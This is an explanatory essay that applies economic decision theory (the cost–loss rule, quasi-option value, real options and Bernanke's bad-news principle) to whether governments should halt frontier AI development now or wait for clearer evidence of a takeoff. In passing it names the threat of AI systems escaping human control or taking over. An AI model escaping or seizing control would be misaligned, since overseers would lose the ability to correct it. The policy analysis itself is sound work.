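# Quasi-option value and the choice between halting AI development now and waiting for clearer evidence of takeoff

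## The choice between halting now and waiting

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, now use them to do much of the research behind the next ones. If that help becomes strong enough, it could lead to a *takeoff*, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research enough that capability grows much faster than before. Some researchers fear that a takeoff would end with humans permanently losing control of AI. Others don't expect this, and point to the cures and wealth that the world would forgo by stopping. A decision-maker who cannot tell who is right can halt the development of more capable models now, or let it continue and decide again later with better evidence. Economists have studied choices of this form since the 1970s, and meteorologists have a related theory of when to act on an uncertain forecast.

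### Signs of takeoff

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a takeoff could come from software alone. AI systems that do research tasks add to the AI research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that add to it further. Chips and factories take years to build, but a company can put an improved model to work almost at once. Several frictions slow this loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

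The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

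A doubling of pace has at least two possible explanations. Claude may be a very good tool that gave its makers a one-off gain, after which progress settles at a new steady rate. Or the gain may be the start of a feedback loop in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. A single year of data does little to distinguish them, and informed people have interpreted it in opposite ways. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the METR report "is missing too much".

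Rapid progress could end well. For the worked examples, suppose that the world is in one of two states. In the *runaway state*, unrestricted development ends in catastrophe, and in the *benign state* it does not. Signs of takeoff may raise the probability of the runaway state without showing which state the world is in. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

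### What halting and waiting mean

To *halt* is to stop developing more capable frontier models while keeping existing ones in use. A *pause* is a halt intended to be temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a halt might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), require approval for runs above 10²², and restrict research into better general-purpose algorithms. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when the paper was written.

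The decision-maker in the arguments below is a government or coalition that can stop every frontier developer at once, which is a large simplification. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

"Waiting" can mean waiting to halt or waiting to build. When Scher and colleagues discuss the objection "Why not wait and pause later?", waiting means that governments put off a halt while companies keep building. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), it means nearly the reverse, letting time pass with the technology held at its present scale. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how to pace a frontier company, uses the word both for a company that postpones development and for one that postpones safety research.

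Here *waiting* means postponing the decision to halt while development continues, not the delay that a halt causes. The exception is the phrase *learning by waiting*, which Koh and Sanguanmoo use for information that arrives as time passes even if the technology does not advance. They contrast it with *learning by doing*, which is information that arrives only as people develop or deploy the technology further.

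### The cost–loss rule

The simplest rule for deciding whether to halt comes from weather forecasting and uses *expected value*, the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 20.

Suppose that someone can pay a cost C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, set out the possible results for the villagers of the fable, who pay C if they run up the hill, whether or not there is a wolf, and lose the flock if they stay at home and there is one. With the runaway state in place of the wolf, the results are these:

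| | Benign state | Runaway state |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | C | C |
| Never halt | 0 | L |

If p is the probability of the runaway state, halting costs C for certain, and never halting has an expected loss of pL. Halting is better when pL > C, or equivalently when

p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the *cost–loss ratio*. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, illustrate the rule for users of European weather forecasts. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, users should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10 percent. If a halt costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 1,000, in any unit, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. At a probability of 0.5 percent, the expected loss from never halting is 5, which is less than the cost of a halt, so halting is not worthwhile. At 2 percent, the expected loss is 20, so halting is worthwhile.

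Someone who follows this rule will often halt in the benign state. When the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, 49 in 50 halts will be unnecessary, but halting is still the better choice given what the decision-maker knows. The threshold also depends on how likely the halt is to work. If a halt prevents the catastrophe only with probability q, it removes qpL of expected loss instead of pL, and the threshold rises to C/(qL). A halt that works half the time is therefore justified only when the probability of catastrophe is above 2 percent, instead of 1 percent.

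Much of the case for halting has this form. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, which in cost–loss terms means they judge that a halt would do less than a tenth as much harm as extinction. Gan's scenario uses a much higher figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent. At that probability, a halt that was sure to work would be justified unless it did more than three quarters as much harm as the catastrophe.

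A person could accept all these numbers and still decline to halt today, because the table compares halting now only with never halting. A government that does not halt this month can still halt next month, so the real alternative to halting now is to continue and decide again later.

That alternative can have a much lower expected cost than either row, because the evidence may improve in the meantime. Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value against an oracle who always knows the weather in advance. Suppose that an oracle will name the state next month, and that a halt will still work then at the same cost of 10. The decision-maker will halt only in the runaway state, so if that state has a probability of 2 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2, compared with 10 for halting now. The difference of 9.8 is the most that information could be worth under these assumptions, and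 real evidence would capture only some of it because no such oracle exists.

The cost–loss rule also makes no allowance for losses that prevent any further decisions. A forecast user who guesses wrong about frost on Tuesday faces the same kind of choice on Wednesday, and over a season the good and bad calls average out. They can't average out after a permanent loss of human control, because there is no next decision. An *irreversible choice* removes options that are impossible or prohibitively difficult to recover later, and the cost–loss table treats it like any other choice. Two bodies of theory address these gaps. Economists study *quasi-option value*, the extra expected value of keeping a choice open that comes from being able to act on later information. Meteorologists have extended the cost–loss rule to decisions repeated over several forecasts.

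### The argument for waiting

The argument for letting development continue, even when the probability of catastrophe is above the cost–loss threshold, needs four premises:

1. The evidence about which state the world is in will become clearer.
2. It will do so while a halt can still prevent catastrophe.
3. A later halt would in fact be carried out.
4. Halting now would give up something that cannot be recovered.

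If all four premises hold, continuing for now loses little because the halt remains available, while halting now loses something permanently. Waiting may then be the better choice if the information is worth more than the risk that remains in the meantime. The argument is weaker if any premise fails, and people who favour waiting do not always say which premises they rely on.

Time alone will not produce clearer evidence. Anthropic withheld the data behind METR's estimate because, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, they were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Another year of redacted reports might leave outsiders about as unsure as they are now. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far companies have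 automated their research, which would make it more likely that waiting brings clearer evidence. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. If that does not change, the decision-maker gains nothing by waiting and might as well apply the cost–loss rule today.

Suppose that the evidence does come, and that it is perfect. It can still come too late. Let x be the chance, in the runaway state, that catastrophe is already past preventing when the evidence arrives. Waiting then has an expected loss of

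p × [1,000x + 10(1 − x)],

and the decision-maker should compare this with the 10 that a halt costs now. If p is 2 percent, waiting wins as long as x is below about one half. If p is 10 percent, x has to be below about 9 percent. So the people most worried about the runaway state can least afford late evidence, and they are also the people who expect a takeoff to be quick. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation of AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past data and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They warn that once such an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

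The case for waiting assumes that a later halt would actually happen, which depends on people and institutions rather than on AI. If no one would use the option to halt, it is worth nothing, however good the evidence. Clear evidence of danger could plausibly make a halt easier to agree on, since far more people will support stopping a system that has shown itself dangerous than stopping one that might be. However, Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and secret state facilities to appear as governments grasp what is at stake, and either development would make a later halt harder to enforce. Agreement is also difficult now. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call for a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

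The argument for waiting needs the fourth premise, that halting causes a lasting loss. If it caused none, a government could halt, study the evidence in safety, and lift the halt if the danger proved unreal. The hope of better evidence would then give it no reason to keep building. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and give up the American lead in AI. Whether such losses are permanent depends partly on whose losses are counted, since a cure delayed by ten years would still help later patients but not those who died waiting for it.

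### The mirror argument for halting now

People who want to halt now can agree that later information is valuable and that one should avoid irreversible choices. They say that continuing is the irreversible choice. A government can lift a halt later, but it cannot erase the knowledge of how to build a model, and humans may never regain control of a system that has escaped it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo formalize this idea. In their model a developer can raise the level of a technology or hold it steady, but can never lower it. Restraint today therefore preserves the option of stopping at the present level tomorrow if bad news arrives, while scaling up removes that option. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to police its use as well as the training of new models, which is far more intrusive. Better algorithms also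 keep lowering the computation needed to reach a given capability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate they cite. The size of the chip cluster that inspectors must watch falls at the same rate, so after two years of waiting they would have to track clusters a ninth as large. On this view a halt becomes more expensive and less reliable with every year of delay, so both C and q in the table above worsen.

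The mirror argument's premises are also open to doubt. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, rather than derive, that technology cannot be reversed. The policy they recommend is also milder than a halt. The regulator limits how fast the technology may scale up and adjusts that limit as information comes in. A full halt prevents learning by doing. If building somewhat stronger models is the only way to find out whether stronger models are dangerous, a halt could leave the world ignorant for a long time, with no good grounds for resuming.

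A government has the legal power to lift a halt, but it may not use it. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. One condition they suggest for ending it is a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). They have reasons for setting such a strict condition, but for most people now living, a halt of several decades would be little different from a permanent one.

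## Quasi-option value

A halt that nobody ever lifts is an irreversible choice. Two 1974 papers about land showed that the usual methods of cost–benefit analysis make irreversible choices look better than they are.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, opened with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain effects as certain. They then considered wild land that somebody could preserve or build on. Building would be permanent, and nobody yet knew how valuable the wild land was, though people might find out later. Arrow and Fisher, who coined the term quasi-option value, showed that the prospect of finding out is a reason to leave the land alone for now.

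In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then compare the totals. Henry proved that this leads them to choose irreversible actions too often. The result holds even for planners who are *risk-neutral*, meaning they value a gamble the same as receiving its average outcome for certain.

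The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost–benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest to show how relying on averages can lead to a wrong decision. Preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, but only 60 if it does not. Leaving it standing for now and converting it to farmland later is worth 140 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, preserving the forest for good is worth 190 on average. But a planner who will know the forest's value before the second decision can preserve it if it is valuable and convert it if it isn't, which is worth 230 on average. Someone who overlooks the chance to learn would convert the forest today for anything above 190, when the right threshold is 230.

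### The two-period model

The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value of leaving the forest standing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) analysed how this quantity relates to the value of information. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) set out the model behind it in Hanemann's notation.

In the first of two periods, the decision-maker chooses between a reversible action (d₁ = 0) and an irreversible one (d₁ = 1). The same choice comes up again in the second period only if the first action was reversible. B₁ is the first-period benefit, which the decision-maker knows. B₂ is the second-period benefit, which depends on an unknown quantity θ, such as the true value of a forest. E is the expected value over the possible values of θ.

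Suppose first that no new information will come. The decision-maker can only pick the second-period action that is better on average, so the reversible action is worth

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Now suppose that the decision-maker will learn θ before the second decision. They can then pick the better action for each value of θ, and the reversible action is worth the average of those best results:

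V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The formulas differ only in whether the averaging comes before the choice or after it. Quasi-option value is the difference between them:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0).

It cannot be negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives this from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages. The irreversible action, by contrast, is worth the same with or without new information:

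V̂(1) = V*(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Information is useful only to someone who still has a decision to make. The right rule is therefore to take the reversible action whenever V̂(0) ≥ V̂(1).

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a kind of tax. A decision-maker who ignores future information compares V*(0) with V*(1) and may choose wrongly. If the irreversible action is taxed by the quasi-option value, the same comparison gives the right answer.

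Fisher and Hanemann illustrated the size of the charge in dollars with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of western Mexico, which plant breeders hoped would yield a perennial crop. The example is partly hypothetical, and its numbers favour clearing the land. They gave preservation only a 25 percent chance of bringing any future benefit, so its expected future benefit was $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion. Clearing the land at once therefore makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would clear it for any excess.

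There are few estimates of quasi-option value from real decisions, and they disagree on how much it matters. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some additional conservation but mattered far less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a chance to learn more was over 75 percent of the average amount respondents would pay for the cleanup.

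### An example in which only halting is irreversible

In the argument for waiting, halting is the irreversible action, as building is in the forest example. So d₁ = 1 now means stopping AI development for good, and d₁ = 0 means continuing it for one more period.

Suppose the runaway state has a probability of 0.1. Relative to stopping for good, continuing for good is worth +100 in the benign state and −1,000 in the runaway state. Suppose also that one more period of development is harmless and that everyone learns which state the world is in when it ends.

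| | Benign state (0.9) | Runaway state (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue for good | +100 | −1,000 | −10 |
| Continue for one period, then decide knowing the state | +100 | 0 | 90 |

Continuing for good has an average result of −10. The cost–loss rule also favours halting over continuing for good. A halt gives up 100 in the benign state and avoids a loss of 1,000 in the runaway state, so it is better when the probability of the runaway state is above 100/1,100, or about 9 percent, and here that probability is 10 percent. But continuing for one period and then deciding with the new information is worth 90, because the decision-maker collects the 100 in the benign state and stops in time in the runaway state. Without the information, the best plan after continuing for a period would be to stop, which is worth 0. So V̂(0) is 90, V*(0) is 0,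 and the quasi-option value is the difference, 90, which favours waiting.

This result depends on the extra period being harmless. The model includes no reason why a world in the runaway state would be safe until everyone knows it is in that state. If catastrophe could happen or become unavoidable during the period, continuing would also be irreversible, and the expected loss would have to be subtracted from the 90.

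The example also assumes that nobody can undo the halt. If a government could lift it without any loss, and the evidence would still arrive during the halt, halting now would also be worth 90.

Quasi-option value is largest when the decision is most evenly balanced. In this example it peaks at about 91, when the probability of the runaway state is at the 9 percent threshold. At 1 percent it is only 10, because the decision-maker would continue anyway and the information matters only in the one case in a hundred where continuing is a mistake. At 50 percent it is 50, because the decision-maker would otherwise halt and the information lets them gain 100 in the half of cases where halting is unnecessary. The information has no value to someone certain of either state.

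Real evidence is less reliable than an announcement of the true state. Suppose the period ends with a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" that is correct 80 percent of the time in either state. If the runaway state initially has a probability of 10 percent, a dangerous verdict raises it to about 31 percent and a safe verdict lowers it to about 3 percent. The decision-maker will halt after a dangerous verdict and continue after a safe one. Continuing for the period is then worth 52 instead of 90. False alarms account for 18 of the difference, and runaway states misjudged as safe account for the other 20. If the verdict were correct less than about 53 percent of the time, the decision-maker would halt regardless of the verdict, and the quasi-option value would be zero.

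Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, proves a general version of this point for the use of natural resources. The prospect of better information is a reason to stay flexible only if different findings would lead to different choices. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is unlikely and gives the runaway state a probability of 2 percent. If the same 80 percent test indicated danger, that probability would rise to about 7.5 percent, which is still below the threshold, so they would continue whatever the result. If they say the world should wait for such evidence before halting, quasi-option value doesn't support their position, because they wouldn't act on the evidence. Their actual reason for continuing is that they already think it is a good bet.

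### How it differs from the value of information

Decision theorists have an older concept, the *expected value of perfect information*, which is the amount by which learning the truth raises the expected value of one's best choice. According to Graham-Tomasi, Jon Conrad, in an article of 1980, was among the economists who interpreted quasi-option value as an expected value of information. Fisher and Hanemann regard this as not quite correct. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has taken the reversible action. The ordinary value of information lets the decision-maker choose the best first step, which may be a different step when information is coming:

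value of information = max{V̂(0), V̂(1)} − max{V*(0), V*(1)}.

In the example so far, both quantities are 90. They differ if the extra period itself causes harm, for example an ordinary, recoverable harm such as a wave of fraud that occurs whichever state the world is in. The table shows the results when this harm is 0, 30 or 95, assuming perfect information arrives at the end of the period.

| Cost of the extra period | Continue, then decide knowing the state | Continue, then decide without information | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Better choice |
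|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | Continue |
| 30 | 60 | −30 | 90 | 60 | Continue |
| 95 | −5 | −95 | 90 | 0 | Halt now |

Quasi-option value stays at 90 whatever the cost of the period, because that cost lowers V̂(0) and V*(0) equally. When the cost is 30, a decision-maker who expects no information halts now and gets 0, while one who expects information continues and gets 60, so the information is worth 60. When the cost is 95, halting now is best with or without information, so information that arrives a period later is worth nothing.

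Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is never smaller than the ordinary value of information in their model, so treating it as the price worth paying for better evidence may overstate that price. In the case where the period costs 95, paying even 1 for evidence at the end of it would be a waste.

People also use the term for different quantities. The OECD measures quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best commitment available today, which would be 60 when the period costs 30 and −5 when it costs 95. Hanemann's definition gives 90 in both cases. A figure for quasi-option value is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

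### Why a positive value does not settle the choice

The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of the reversible action, V̂(0) − V̂(1). That net benefit can be negative. In the example, it is −5 when the extra period costs 95, although the quasi-option value is 90. The 90 is the amount by which someone would undervalue continuing if they ignored the information to come. They would value it at −95 instead of the correct −5, but −5 is still worse than the 0 they would get by halting.

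In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that one then balances those benefits against the costs "in the usual way". So a permanent halt can be the right choice even when waiting would bring excellent evidence about takeoff.

Freeman and his critics agreed that quasi-option value should not be added to an analysis that already allows for learning. In the example, the value of −5 is based on the decision-maker stopping if the state turns out to be runaway. Adding the quasi-option value of 90 would give 85, which would wrongly favor continuing. It should be added only to a calculation that ignores learning, where it turns −95 into −5. Someone debating AI could easily make the same mistake by assuming that governments will halt if the evidence turns bad, using that assumption to argue that continuing has a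 low expected loss, and then citing the option of halting later as an additional reason to continue.

Quasi-option value leaves out the value of being able to halt later even without learning anything, which Traeger (2013) calls the *simple option value*. *What's the Option?* starts by comparing acting now with never acting. In the AI example with a costless period, halting now is worth 0 and never halting is worth −10, so halting now appears better by 10. The simple option value is also 10, the difference between halting after one period and never halting. Traeger's rule is to take the irreversible action now only if its advantage over never taking it exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. That sum is 90 + 10 = 100, so the decision-maker should wait.

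When the loss from the extra period is 95, the two option values are unchanged, but the value of never halting becomes −105. Halting now is therefore better than never halting by 105. This advantage exceeds 100 by 5, the same margin as in the direct comparison, so the decision-maker should halt now.

### Risk premiums and caution

Quasi-option value has almost the same name as an older concept in economics, *option value*. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod proposed that people place a value on keeping something available, such as a park they may never visit, beyond the value they expect to get from using it. Later economists attributed this extra value to risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected value for a more certain outcome.

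Suppose a person has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would be worth 20 to them. The expected value of access is 10. If they would pay 12 today for guaranteed access, their option value in Weisbrod's sense is 2. This is a risk premium, like the amount by which an insurance premium exceeds the expected claim. Bishop (1982), in *Option value*, found that for a risk-averse person the value can be positive, negative or zero. It can be negative, for example, for someone who would visit only in a year when they were well off. They might pay less than 10, since they would also owe the fee in a year when money was short.

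Quasi-option value comes only from learning, and nobody in the park example learns anything that changes a later decision. The AI example involves no risk aversion, since the 90 is a difference between two averages. A risk-averse government might well give the catastrophe more weight than −1,000, but it would do so by changing the payoffs, and could then calculate the quasi-option value in the same way. Fisher notes that economists have sometimes called both quantities "option value", so "the option value of continuing" could refer to either.

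Quasi-option value also differs from a general preference for caution. The two are easy to confuse because the first applications were environmental, and preserving a forest is both reversible and cautious. In the AI example, most people would consider halting more cautious, but quasi-option value favours continuing because the halt is permanent and the extra period is harmless. If the evidence could never improve, quasi-option value would fall to zero, but a cautious person's reasons for caution would not change. The case for halting because the stakes are so high, or because humanity should not gamble with its survival, therefore has to be argued separately from quasi-option value.

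### Choices of degree

The two-period model yields a clear result partly because the choice is all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed, so it is always best to develop all of it or none. But many proposals for AI are matters of degree. A government could lower the ceiling on training runs a little or a lot, and the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model limits how fast the technology grows without stopping it.

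Hanemann warned that some of the conclusions need modification when the decision-maker can choose from a range of levels. More information still cannot lower the value of any given first step, but it may not follow that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should commit to less. Graham-Tomasi finds that, without further restrictions, expecting to learn more can either raise or lower the best initial commitment. If quasi-option value is defined as the tax that corrects a short-sighted decision, it can therefore be negative. A more flexible position lets the decision-maker make more use of the information, but it also has an opportunity cost, which can be larger or smaller than this benefit.

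*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that Henry's effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another, but it holds whenever greater flexibility makes information more valuable to the decision-maker. Applying this condition to a partial halt would require knowing whether next year's evidence would be more useful to a government that had allowed more development in the meantime or to one that had allowed less.

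## Real options

Finance economists developed a theory of irreversible choices independently of the environmental economists. Their typical case is a firm that can build a factory now or later. The firm is much like the holder of a *call option*, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, who loses that right by using it. Economists call such opportunities *real options* because they concern physical projects instead of shares. The standard text is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. They measure *real option value*, which is how much more an opportunity is worth when the decision can be postponed than when it must be made now or never.

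### The investment threshold

Suppose that a firm can start a project at any time by paying a cost I, which it can never get back. The finished project would be worth V today, but V rises and falls unpredictably. Under the usual rule, the firm invests if V is greater than I. In Dixit and Pindyck's model it should wait until V reaches a higher threshold,

V* = [b/(b − 1)] × I,

where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

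The interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income the firm forgoes while it waits, as a fraction of the finished project's value, V. The volatility, σ, measures how widely V swings in a year. In the standard example, both rates are 4 percent and the volatility is 20 percent. Then (r − δ)/σ² is zero and 2r/σ² is 2, so b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The multiple b/(b − 1) is also 2, so the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, had already found that it can be best to wait until benefits are twice the cost under "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions.

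Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule as a trade-off between a larger and a later net benefit. Suppose a project costs 100 and its value, V, is now also 100. A firm that plans to invest when V first reaches 150 will then gain 50, but V may take many years to reach 150 or may never do so. In the model, a payment of 1 on the day that V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)ᵇ today, so with b = 2 the plan is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. The best plan is to invest at 200, twice the cost, and it is worth 25. A plan to invest at 300 is worth about 22 again, because the larger gain is much less likely to come soon.

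The multiple rises from 2 to about 3.7 if volatility is 40 percent instead of 20, and falls to about 1.4 if volatility is 10 percent. It also falls to about 1.4 if the payout rate doubles to 8 percent, since the firm then loses more income each year it waits.

### The bad-news principle

A smaller example, adapted from Dixit and Pindyck's book with slightly altered numbers, shows where the value of waiting comes from. A factory costs 1,650 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year on, the price will be either 300 or 100 forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 percent.

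If the firm builds now, it pays 1,650, earns 200 this year, and gets later income worth 2,000 today on average. Its expected gain is 550. If it waits a year, it builds only if the price rises. In that case, the later income is worth 3,000 in today's money and the cost, paid a year later, is worth 1,500. The firm gains 1,500 half the time, so waiting is worth 750. The real option value is the difference, 200.

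Now suppose the high price would be 400 instead of 300. Building now is worth 1,050 and waiting is worth 1,250, so the advantage of waiting is still 200. But if the low price would be 50 instead of 100, the advantage of waiting grows to 450. This is the *bad-news principle* from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983). Given the current return, only the possible bad news affects whether to invest now or wait. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains that a firm that invests today and a firm that waits for good news will both collect the profits once the good news arrives, so those profits don't affect the choice.

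Bernanke turned this into a rule. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs 50, because the firm loses 200 of revenue but saves 150 by paying for the factory later. The probability of a mistake is one half, and its size is 500, because the firm would have paid the equivalent of 1,500 for income worth 1,000. Half of 500 is 250, which is more than 50, so the firm should wait.

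The rule holds even for people who enjoy risk, but only if waiting brings new information. If the firm could learn the price only by building, waiting would gain it nothing and lose it 50. Bernanke also showed why delay is worth most when people know little. He pictured an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, with a white marble added for each favourable observation and a black one for each unfavourable one. If the urn holds two of each, one more black marble lowers the share of white from 50 to 40 percent. If it holds 200 of each, the share hardly changes.

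### How it differs from quasi-option value

In the factory example, quasi-option value is the gain from learning the price, given that the firm has not built this year. A firm that waited but learned nothing would still build next year, with an expected gain of 500. Learning the price raises the expected gain to 750, so the quasi-option value is 250, compared with a real option value of 200.

Fisher argued that quasi-option value and real option value were the same, which would have let environmental economists draw on the much larger literature on investment. Yet *Information and the concept of option value* had already distinguished quasi-option value from the measure in Bernanke's article. Mensink and Requate (2005) rejected Fisher's proof in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*. They showed that real option value also includes a *pure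 postponement value*, the gain or loss from acting later when no information comes. Here the postponement value is 500 − 550 = −50, so a quasi-option value of 250 gives a real option value of 250 − 50 = 200. Bernanke's rule compares the 250 with the 50.

The pure postponement value depends on what the firm earns in the first year, which makes no difference to what it would learn:

| First-year revenue | Build now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Pure postponement value | Real option value |
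|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 750 | 500 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 150 | 500 | 750 | 500 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 200 | 550 | 750 | 500 | 250 | −50 | 200 |
| 500 | 850 | 750 | 500 | 250 | −350 | 0 |

When the first-year revenue is 500, the two components add up to −100, but the real option value is zero because nobody has to use an option to postpone. Traeger's general formula includes this correction.

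Fisher was right in some cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that the measures coincide if even a firm that expected no news would postpone, and if waiting to learn is compared with that firm's plan. When the first-year revenue is 100, such a firm would build next year and expect 500. Waiting to learn is worth 250 more, which equals the quasi-option value. The figure of 300 in the table comes from Dixit and Pindyck's stricter comparison, in which the firm must build now or never.

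Real option value is the more convenient measure for someone who only wants to know what to do. If it is positive, they should postpone. If it is zero, Traeger advises following the usual rule and acting if the expected net benefit is positive. Quasi-option value cannot be used this way. In the earlier AI example, it stayed at 90 even when halting at once was the better choice, whereas the real option value of postponing that halt was zero.

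### Launching a system and restricting one

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to launch a more capable system and can never fully undo a launch. In real-options terms, the launch is the investment, the expected permanent harm is its cost, and the good the system would do during the delay is the payout forgone by waiting. With a multiple of 2, a launch would be justified only if the expected benefits were at least twice the expected harm.

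The bad-news principle weakens a common argument for launching quickly, that the benefits could be enormous. If a system could cure a disease next year as well as this year, doubling the value of the cure raises the value of launching now and launching later equally. Only losses caused by the delay, such as the deaths of patients in the meantime, favour launching now. Those losses may still be large, since a more valuable system also does more good each year. Bernanke found that when an investment can be of any size, people should start smaller when they know less. For an AI company, that might mean launching to a few customers first.

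A government deciding whether to restrict AI development can treat the restriction as the investment. The restriction permanently gives up some progress in order to prevent harm, and the bad news would be the discovery that AI had been safe all along. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect whether to restrict now or later, provided that a later restriction would still prevent it. A government that will learn the truth in time, and act on it, loses nothing more by waiting if the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse. Anyone who argues from the size of the catastrophe to an immediate halt also has to show that it could happen, or become unavoidable, during the wait.

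The same theory therefore favours delay in both decisions, which is a problem for anyone who controls both. In the cost–loss example, a halt costs 10, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and the ordinary threshold is 1 percent. If the multiple is 2 for either act, the thresholds differ depending on which act is treated as the investment. If launching is the investment, its benefit of 10 must be at least twice the expected harm, so the launch should wait unless the probability is 0.5 percent or less. If restricting is the investment, the expected harm must be at least twice the cost of 10, so the restriction should wait unless the probability is 2 percent or more. Between 0.5 and 2 percent, the government should postpone both the launch and the restriction, which is impossible because postponing the launch is a restriction.

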